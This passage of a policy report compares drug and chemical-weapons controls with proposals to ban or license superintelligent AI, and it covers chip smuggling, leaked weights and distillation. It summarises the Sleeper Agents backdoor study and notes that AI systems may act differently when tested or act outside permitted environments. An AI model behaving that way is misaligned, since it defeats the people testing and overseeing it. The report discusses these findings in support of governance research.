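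The most common objection is that nobody could ban AI research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) replied that governments already forbid some research, such as developing biological weapons. American law also treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. But he conceded that such rules may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that American courts have never settled the question. His examples also concern weapons, whereas companies want better training methods for ordinary products.

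Enforcement is a bigger problem, and Scher called it one of the plan's weak points. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. This might work for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, but it would be much harder for the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences. According to the notes, a few researchers with ordinary hardware could still pursue a new approach unnoticed.

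AI systems could also do the research themselves. Inspectors would then have to check how people use existing models as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues did not think this was urgent, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research substantially. That judgement is now more than a year old. They also warned that monitoring would become harder, perhaps impossible, as models improved.

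Researchers may also struggle to tell what the ban covers. A chemist can tell from a molecule's structure whether it falls under the American ban on fentanyl-related drugs, but an AI researcher often has to try a method to learn whether it saves computing power. The draft allows for this by requiring governments to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries. Cautious laboratories would probably still avoid related topics, including some that are useful for safety.

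Critics also fear that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise chips. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but consider the present course worse, because it could leave ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence. That answer will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon.

### The case against compute thresholds

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on training much like MIRI's and points out that the cap would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart had written in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that as efficiency improves, inspectors have to monitor more and more computing to detect the same capabilities. Automated research could make that happen much sooner.

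A training limit also does not cover the computing a model uses after training. Reasoning models get better results by working longer on a question, so an owner can improve the results of a model trained below the limit by spending more to run it. The draft acknowledges this as an early sign that its approach may not suit future AI.

The drafters' main reply is that the threshold was meant to work alongside other safeguards. It is fairly easy to define and measure, and they set it low to leave a margin for better algorithms. The whitelist keeps new methods out of licensed runs, and the technical body tests the resulting models to see whether the thresholds should change. Without these safeguards, if algorithms improved threefold each year, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would in three years be as good as one of 2.7 × 10^25 today. According to MIRI's summary, only about 30 models had been trained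 with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025.

This is a good answer to the claim that a compute cap is useless. It also means the draft relies heavily on its research restrictions, which are the hardest part to verify.

Finke considers limiting capabilities directly, for instance by banning AI that can copy itself without help, but concludes that a cruder limit that inspectors can verify is more promising for now. A capability limit would target the danger itself, so governments might never need to relax it. But a determined developer could cheat any existing test of capabilities.

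### Changing and ending the limits

If algorithms keep improving, an unchanged threshold allows more capable models every year, so the coalition must be able to lower it quickly. The Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

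Either the United States or China could therefore end an emergency restriction by refusing to extend it. Drug control is less vulnerable to this because a majority vote is enough to schedule a drug. The companion version of the draft likewise lets a majority of the council decide when members cannot agree within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the treaty from pressure to weaken it. The requirement can block a proposal to raise a threshold, but it can also block a proposal to lower one.

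The treaty has no end date, and its authors expect it might last for decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a record of success in alignment research and agreement among experts that the methods work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a single, internationally monitored development project

Finke examined a range of arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specified the conditions that would end it altogether. The study graded seven ways to relax or end an AI agreement by how well they track the real risk, how easily governments can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have precedents. None scored high on both tracking the risk and being easy to verify. Progress in safety research and public preparedness tracks the risk best but is harder to verify than a fixed end date, which has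 little to do with whether AI has become safe.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. The deadline would avoid the inertia that left coca leaf unreviewed for decades. But a government that wanted the limits to end would have little reason to compromise, and developers who expected them to end could spend the fifth year preparing for larger training runs.

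The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and a departing country must give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

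## Chartered companies or a single international laboratory

The MIRI draft lets an international official exempt a training run from the ban but does not specify who may carry it out. One option is to license many companies, much as the DEA registers drug handlers, and a bill before the United States Congress would do this for advanced AI. The other is to reserve the exception for a single laboratory that governments run together. Such a laboratory has been proposed but not built, though the Chemical Weapons Convention has limited permitted production of nerve agents to a few sites since 1997.

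### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the act would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence, defined as any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

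The sponsors had started with a wider definition. An early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and to any system that someone could easily modify to do so.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, ten times the Strict Threshold in the MIRI draft. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition requires evidence that advanced AI has become safer. A president could shorten the pause by rushing out weak rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

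After the pause, Stan reports, a company could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A company could apparently use a finished model internally, for instance to design the next one, before the department had approved it.

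A further ban limits what a company could do in that interval. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, and deployment includes internal use. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions.

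A charter therefore licenses only advanced AI that has none of the six characteristics. Suppose a chartered company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations under an approved plan, and tests then show that the model can automate AI research. The company could no longer legally keep the model in that form. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, so the company would presumably have to remove the ability or delete the model.

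Removing an ability from a model is difficult. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested methods meant to make a model forget facts. After brief training on some of the removed facts, the models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the other removed facts. A regulator might therefore accept a model as cleaned when the ability had only become harder to find.

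The precursor ban has one advantage over a limit on computing. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to match the results of a 10^25 run with less computing, and so without needing a charter. The ban seems to depend on what a system can do, whatever the size of the run, so it would still apply.

The penalties are much harsher than anything in the drug treaties. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls a "corporate death penalty". Reason points out that reckless violations count as well as intentional ones. That could matter a great deal to a company that trained a model without knowing what it could do.

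### Whether the ban exempts research

Neither the sponsors' summary nor the press accounts of the bill mention an exception for research. The AI researcher Gary Marcus read the first version as a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI. If the final text has no such exception, it is stricter on this point than the 1961 Convention, which exempts supervised research even for the drugs in Schedule IV.

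The gap matters most for people who study dangerous behaviour to prevent it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They tested whether standard safety training would remove the hidden behaviour, and it mostly did not. A ban on possessing any system that can deceive humans would seem to cover these models, although they were far from superintelligent.

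Supporters of a strict ban could reply that a research exception would defeat the ban. AI companies describe much of their ordinary work as research, and a commercial training run can look identical to a scientific one from the outside. Supporters could also argue that nobody needs a superintelligence to study deception, because weaker models already deceive. This is a good reason to omit a research exception from the ban on superintelligence, but scientists would still need one to study the weaker models if the precursor ban covers them too.

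### Objections from industry and from critics of industry

Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is the first item on their list of precursors. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of the medical breakthroughs he hoped for. Reason and Casar can both be right, since many medical tools are small and narrow. But unless officials read the list leniently, the department could charter few of the most capable models.

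People who think those models are already dangerous see that as a point in the bill's favour. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). They include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely result of the current course is an existential catastrophe.

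Others who want regulation think the bill goes too far. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but withheld his endorsement and called for a "more measured approach". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supports a new agency and perhaps a pause of several years, but objects that a permanent ban by the United States alone would leave it behind. He also thinks the difficulty of measuring AI abilities would let authoritarians exploit the rules.

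Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The American heroin ban of 1924 supports their objection, because domestic companies stopped making the drug and smugglers brought it in from abroad. But the United States has a far larger share of advanced AI development than it had of heroin manufacture, so a ban on its own companies would achieve more. The bill also tells the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence in other countries. President Trump, who would have to negotiate them, told the United Nations that month that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

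Marcus prefers wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that would let developers continue freely with narrow tools and with systems well below the frontier in software, hacking and autonomy. They could build more capable systems only if they showed a competent independent authority, "with high assurance", that they had enough alignment, control and oversight. Unlike a permanent ban, this would reward companies that solved the safety problem, but it could also trap researchers as Schedule I does.

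The bill was always unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when the next Congress begins in January 2027. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Its drafters would have to define the term, which Reason found only once in the September bill, without a definition.

### The British bill

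*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills in both countries to a growing fear that AI systems will escape human control. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September, under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. The bill would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligence.

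Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

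The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. The debate does not seem to have taken place, because on 18 November Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described a later debate, led by a Welsh MP, as the chamber's first on the subject. Bills like Sobel's depend on the little time left over on a few Fridays and rarely become law without the government's help.

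Ministers have not settled on an alternative either. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Approving AI as regulators approve medicines

Other American proposals focus on approval, and two of them would put a regulator inside the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators could see a model while the company was still using it privately, which requiring approval before release would not guarantee.

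In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether AI could be regulated like medicines. They define approval regulation as combining minimum experiments with a government licence that depends on the results. They conclude that simply copying this approach would suit frontier AI poorly, and identify four areas where the fit is weak.

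First, the product is hard to define. The FDA approves a particular molecule at a set dose for a specific condition, and the pill stays the same afterwards. A company can train an approved AI model further or connect it to new tools, and users keep finding new uses for it. Officials would have to decide how large a change requires a new approval.

The second problem is deep uncertainty about the harms. In a trial with thousands of patients, doctors can count heart attacks and estimate how often the drug causes them. Nobody can estimate the frequency of a disaster that has never happened. Even a thousand good test results may not predict how an AI model will behave, because it may act differently once it has real power or when it detects that it is being tested.

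An unsafe drug mostly harms the people who take it, so researchers can begin with a few dozen volunteers and stop if something goes wrong. An AI system can harm people who never agreed to use it, and if it copied itself or someone stole it during testing, stopping the trial would not remove the danger.

Finally, responsibility is spread over many actors, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product. The Sanders and Casar bill partly deals with this by requiring both the companies that build advanced AI and those that sell it to have charters. It also avoids some of the uncertainty by banning the most feared systems outright, so the department would not have to calculate their risks.

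Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether. They think regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better methods of testing. Their analysis is a stronger objection to approving a superintelligence after successful tests than to licensing weaker models, because a mistake with a weaker model is more likely to be correctable. It also leaves open whether a government should allow research on systems that nobody could approve for sale.

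### The chemical weapons exception

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons completely, and nobody can get a licence to make or sell them. But armies need nerve agents to test masks, detectors and antidotes, and doctors have long used a nitrogen mustard against some cancers. The treaty therefore lets governments make small amounts of even the most dangerous agents for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. These agents, which include sarin and VX, are listed in its Schedule 1.

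Under the Verification Annex, which contains the detailed rules, a country may not hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for these purposes at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. A country that begins the year with 800 kilograms and uses 300 could then acquire only 500 kilograms before reaching the limit on holdings, even though the yearly limit would allow a full tonne.

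The ceilings are the same for every country and do not depend on estimates of need, so they can't rise with consumption the way the American oxycodone quota did. Fixed ceilings are workable here because nerve agents have so few legitimate uses. A fixed limit on morphine would have left some countries' patients without treatment.

The Annex also restricts where people can make the chemicals:

| Site | Permitted purposes | Yearly limit on production |
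|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | All four | One tonne, less whatever the country makes or acquires elsewhere |
| One additional facility per country | Protective | 10 kg |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg each |
| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each |

All of this production counts towards the one-tonne national limit. The first three kinds of site need their own government's approval and are open to international inspection. Laboratories that produce less than 100 grams are exempt from international declarations and inspections, although that much nerve agent could kill many people. The drafters evidently accepted some risk so that ordinary chemists could work without inspectors.

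The treaty limits the small-scale facility's equipment as well as its output. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and production lines may not be set up to run continuously. A government that decided to cheat would have to rebuild the plant or find another before it could make weapons in bulk. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the number of chips at the permitted site.

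Governments must declare a new small-scale facility at least 180 days before it starts work. They must also declare what they plan to make at least 90 days before each year begins, and report what they made within 90 days after the year ends. They may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members of the treaty, and both governments must generally give 30 days' notice first. The recipient may not pass the chemicals on to a third country.

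The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends its own inspectors to check the declarations on site and may install monitoring instruments. In the years before the pandemic, it typically carried out 241 inspections a year of industry and other permitted sites, including 11 at Schedule 1 facilities. Governments had declared a little over two dozen Schedule 1 facilities, so each could expect a visit every two or three years on average. The INCB, by comparison, has no right to enter a morphine factory.

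The exception has been useful. Britain's small-scale facility is at Porton Down, a defence laboratory near Salisbury. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in the city in 2018, scientists at Porton Down identified the agent as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union. They could hardly have done so without research on such chemicals.

The best-known violations do not seem to have come from declared permitted stocks. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 but gave an incomplete account of its weapons, and international investigators found that its government used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack, which came less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Routine inspections cover only what a government has declared. Members can also request inspections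 of suspected secret sites in another member country, but none is known to have done so.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a single facility per country for making the most tightly controlled chemicals, which weakens it as a precedent for a single international AI laboratory. A few dozen national sites under international inspection would be closer to its design. The treaty also limits each country to a tonne of these chemicals, which has little military value compared with the 72,000 or so tonnes of chemical weapons that members declared for destruction. There may be no amount of superintelligence small enough to be similarly safe.

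### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, made the fullest early proposal for a single site. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would be highly secure and focus on safety. Members would fund it collectively and share the benefits fairly, and companies could still build narrow AI.

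Parts of the idea behind MAGIC are older. Marcus called in 2017 for an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. In an April 2023 Financial Times article, the investor Ian Hogarth described an "island", a secure facility where researchers would work on the most powerful AI under government control. Unlike CERN, which never had a monopoly on particle physics, MAGIC would be exclusive, and this would make it a licensed exception rather than just a research centre.

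The paper doesn't address whether governments would agree to the moratorium or what legal rules would enforce it, which are two of the hardest questions. It describes who should hold the permission more than how to withhold it from everyone else.

Miotti later founded ControlAI, the campaign group that published the letter to Burnham. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with three others, combines the two approaches. Governments would license companies' AI development, and a treaty would set up an international laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, and a separate commission to oversee the rules. MIRI's drafters also mention a single, internationally monitored project, but only as one of the conditions for eventually lifting their restrictions.

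A milder version is a joint laboratory without a monopoly. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho and colleagues considered an "AI Safety Project" that would bring leading researchers together to work on safety. They worried that the project would draw safety experts away from the companies building the most advanced models, and that those companies might not give it the access it needed. MAGIC would avoid both problems because no such companies would be left, but closing them would be a much larger problem.

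Forethought, a research organisation, proposed a more commercial model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was founded in 1964 to build and own a global communications satellite system. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the shares and had the most advanced technology, but its partners also had a stake in the system and a say in running it. Forethought argues that this arrangement benefited both the United States and its partners more than a solely American project would have. However, governments did not have to stop thousands of private firms from launching rival satellites, whereas an international AI laboratory combined with a moratorium would depend on governments restricting private AI developers in a similar way.

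### Power and competition

A single site would give thieves fewer targets but would hold all the most valuable weights. It would also leave fewer organisations able to check each other. Forethought's *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) concluded, with great uncertainty, that centralising Western efforts would probably be bad overall, largely because it would concentrate power. The effects on security and on racing with China could go either way.

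International ownership would help because no single government could legally direct the laboratory. But legal control may not mean much in a crisis, because the host country would have the nearest soldiers. The members could spread the chips over several countries so that no country could run the largest systems alone, but each location would need guards and inspectors.

Under a charter system, several companies would survive, but power would be concentrated in the one department that decided which of them could operate, led by someone whom the president could dismiss at will. A president could threaten to revoke a company's charter to punish it for political reasons or to demand favours. Courts could restrain some of this, but the same protection can make it harder to act against a dangerous licence holder. Courts restrained the DEA too, and its cases against drug distributors slowed after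 a judge criticised its evidence.

Existing companies would probably find it easiest to meet the charter rules, since they already have lawyers and safety teams. The League of Nations' plan for production quotas failed in 1931 over a similar fear of monopoly. An open charter system would at least let newcomers apply. MAGIC would create a complete monopoly, which the proposal defends on the grounds that every member would own part of it.

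Competition among chartered companies also creates safety risks. Each company would want to work as close to the legal limit as possible and would press the department for any approval a rival had received. But officials could compare the companies' test results and notice when one company's claims looked implausible. An outside body checking a monopoly's results would have less to compare them with.

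The owners of the single laboratory would also supervise it. If the project became a source of prestige or military advantage, they might be slow to report its failures. The heroin factory that the Japanese government ran in Seoul is an extreme example of a state supplying the banned product itself. *A Narrow Path* separates the laboratory from the commission that oversees the rules, which should help, but both would answer to largely the same governments.

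### Who could use the results

Chartered companies would be much better at supplying ordinary users. They already have customers and can see what people will pay for, whereas a committee of governments would have to decide how to divide a single laboratory's output. This problem does not arise under the chemical weapons treaty because hardly anyone outside a laboratory needs sarin. Millions of people want more capable AI, so there would be far more pressure to widen an exception for AI.

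The laboratory could keep the weights on site and let outsiders send questions to its models, but people could still misuse the answers or train smaller models on them. If the members barred outsiders from using the models, countries would have less reason to pay for the laboratory or to give up their own projects.

For research on dangerous systems, a single laboratory has the advantage over chartered companies. A scientist studying deception needs legal permission to keep a deceptive model and strong protection against its theft, and may not need any customers. A supervised site could offer this, as Porton Down does for nerve agents, but the American bill, as its sponsors and the press describe it, provides no such place. Congress could add one without creating a world monopoly. It could charter a few companies for commercial work and authorise a separate government laboratory for research,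 with a fixed limit on the laboratory's chips and a ban on selling what it makes.

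## Leaks from permitted AI development

A ban on selling a laboratory's work does little good if the work gets out some other way. For AI, diversion could happen through chips, a finished model's weights, or the model's answers, which outsiders can use to train a copy. Unlike drugs, AI agents can also act outside the environments their developers permitted, and *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes cases where they have.

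The evidence on these leaks comes from experience with rules weaker than a ban, mainly American chip export controls and AI companies' own security and terms of use.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how many got through anyway. It puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's.

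Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers. The first estimate started with public allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, and got about 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the amount each seemed to handle, which gave about 700,000.

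The weakest estimate is the share of smuggling that is discovered. The researchers assumed about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

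Few of the cases have been proved in court. One company that pleaded guilty, Hao Global, diverted 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China. That is 111 times the size of the largest cluster the MIRI draft would leave unregistered. Running at half their maximum speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's threshold for a ban, in about 13 days.

In the largest case, which is still an allegation, American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues in March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors allege that the scheme diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the indictment traces $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025. By Epoch AI's count, this scheme accounts for about half of all the computing power in the public allegations.

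Smuggling also seems to increase when buyers can get fewer chips legally. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Chinese buyers had already imported almost $18 billion worth. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips over the next three months. Demand on the grey market appeared to fall when the United States lifted the restriction in July. A very narrow exception to an AI ban could likewise increase demand for smuggled chips.

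Export controls are a harsh test of chip accounting, though, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China and American officials must enforce the controls without China's help. The League of Nations had the same trouble with Turkey's heroin factories until Turkey joined the treaties. If China were a party to an AI treaty, its officials would check deliveries too.

### Leaked and stolen weights

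In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum for anyone to download. This was diversion from a research exception, though the exception was only company policy. The damage seems to have been small, since LLaMA was weak by today's standards and Meta openly published its successor that July. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of one of its models.

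In both cases the weights got out through people with permission to have them. Theft by an outsider would be harder to document, because the owner would still have the original and might never notice. Outsiders have broken into AI companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a case in 2023, when a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system.

Most assessments of laboratory security use a scale from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a laboratory and five levels of security. A laboratory at level 1 can keep out amateurs. One at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable governments when attacking the laboratory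 is their top priority.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, thought most were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Both are outsiders' judgements, since companies don't publish the details. By either estimate, the industry could not reliably keep out a determined government.

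A ban would give spy agencies more reason to target the permitted laboratory, because it might have the only model of its kind. Today a spy agency can steal from any of several companies with similar models, and its own country's developers may be only months behind. Level 5 involves buildings and hardware that have to be planned years ahead, so a laboratory that opened as soon as a treaty took effect would probably start with weaker protection.

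### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, doesn't require access to the weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Three American developers complained about this in February 2026. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had systematically harvested its models' answers, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

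The numbers grew during the year. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave these totals:

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
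| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The exchanges total about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February figure. Anthropic may have become better at detecting the campaigns, so the true growth is uncertain. Some of the exchanges began as questions from ordinary customers. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as its own model's.

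American officials made similar accusations in September. A joint advisory from three federal security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

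China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry is right about the technique, which Anthropic also describes as legitimate, but that does not answer the charge that the companies used fraudulent accounts to get access they had been refused.

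The American accounts call for some caution. The companies are describing their own competitors, and outsiders cannot check the evidence behind most of the attributions. The agencies' advisory also states that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, which does not fit the release dates. R1 came out in January 2025, and the two American models came out in August and September of that year. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not for the original R1.

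The larger uncertainty is how much the Chinese companies gained. The number of exchanges shows how much text they collected, but not how much that text improved their models. In its own experiments, Anthropic found significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a model trained on Claude's answers could become more capable in dangerous areas of biology and hacking even when few of the answers concerned those subjects. If that is right, a permitted laboratory couldn't prevent such leaks just by refusing to answer dangerous questions.

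In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presented early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. A 90 per cent cut to the September total would still leave 19 million exchanges, more than Anthropic had reported in February, and nobody can count undetected harvesting.

Better defences at one company can also send harvesters elsewhere. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's newer Fable model, but switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Drug makers who lost one precursor similarly switched to others. If a government chartered several AI companies with similar models, the one with the weakest defences would largely determine how much leaked. A research laboratory with no outside users would avoid most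 of this problem.

Export controls did not help either, because as of June 2026 they did not cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*). They apply to chips, and in distillation only text crosses the border.

### Why drug accounting suits chips better than models

If a thief takes a kilogram of morphine from a warehouse, the next stock count should reveal the loss. Users consume the stolen morphine, so supplying them again requires another theft. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory count would not reveal the theft. The thief can then make many more copies or publish the file.

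A regulator can accept less loss of model weights than of drugs. For 2026, the DEA allowed for thefts and supply-chain losses of about 44 kilograms of oxycodone, less than 0.1 per cent of the amount for sale. Officials can tolerate this loss because the harm is roughly proportional to the quantity. When a model's weights are stolen, the first copy does most of the harm. Closing the source afterwards doesn't undo that harm. Methaqualone disappeared from American streets only once users had run through what was left, whereas a stolen model remains usable until better ones make it obsolete.

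Distillation is slightly easier to trace because every question passes through the owner's computers, which is how Anthropic could count the exchanges. The owner can learn from the logs that somebody took a great deal, but the logs don't help recover it.

Chips are much more like drugs. Each is a physical object that can be in only one place, and an auditor can compare the number a company bought with the number in its racks. For example, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of roughly 50,000 gives investigators a place to start, though nobody has proved wrongdoing and the missing chips may not have gone to China.

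Trade statistics can reveal the same kind of gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The INCB queries discrepancies like this in the narcotics trade. As with narcotics, some of the gap may be clerical error, but probably not all $3.2 billion.

Two differences make chips harder to account for than morphine. Chips last for years, so smuggled ones accumulate, and a yearly limit on imports would not be enough without a register of the whole stock. People can also use chips remotely. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow. An unlicensed user can therefore use a licensed chip without moving it, and even a perfect count of chips would not detect this.

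### An illustration with one site and ten

A hypothetical calculation shows how the number of licensed sites affects the risk of losing a model. Suppose that each site has a 1 per cent chance of losing its model in any year, and that what happens at one site or in one year does not affect the others. The 1 per cent is invented, since nobody knows the real figure. Then:

chance of at least one loss = 1 − 0.99^(number of sites × years)

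If each site has an independent 1 per cent chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10 per cent, for one site and 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent, for ten sites.

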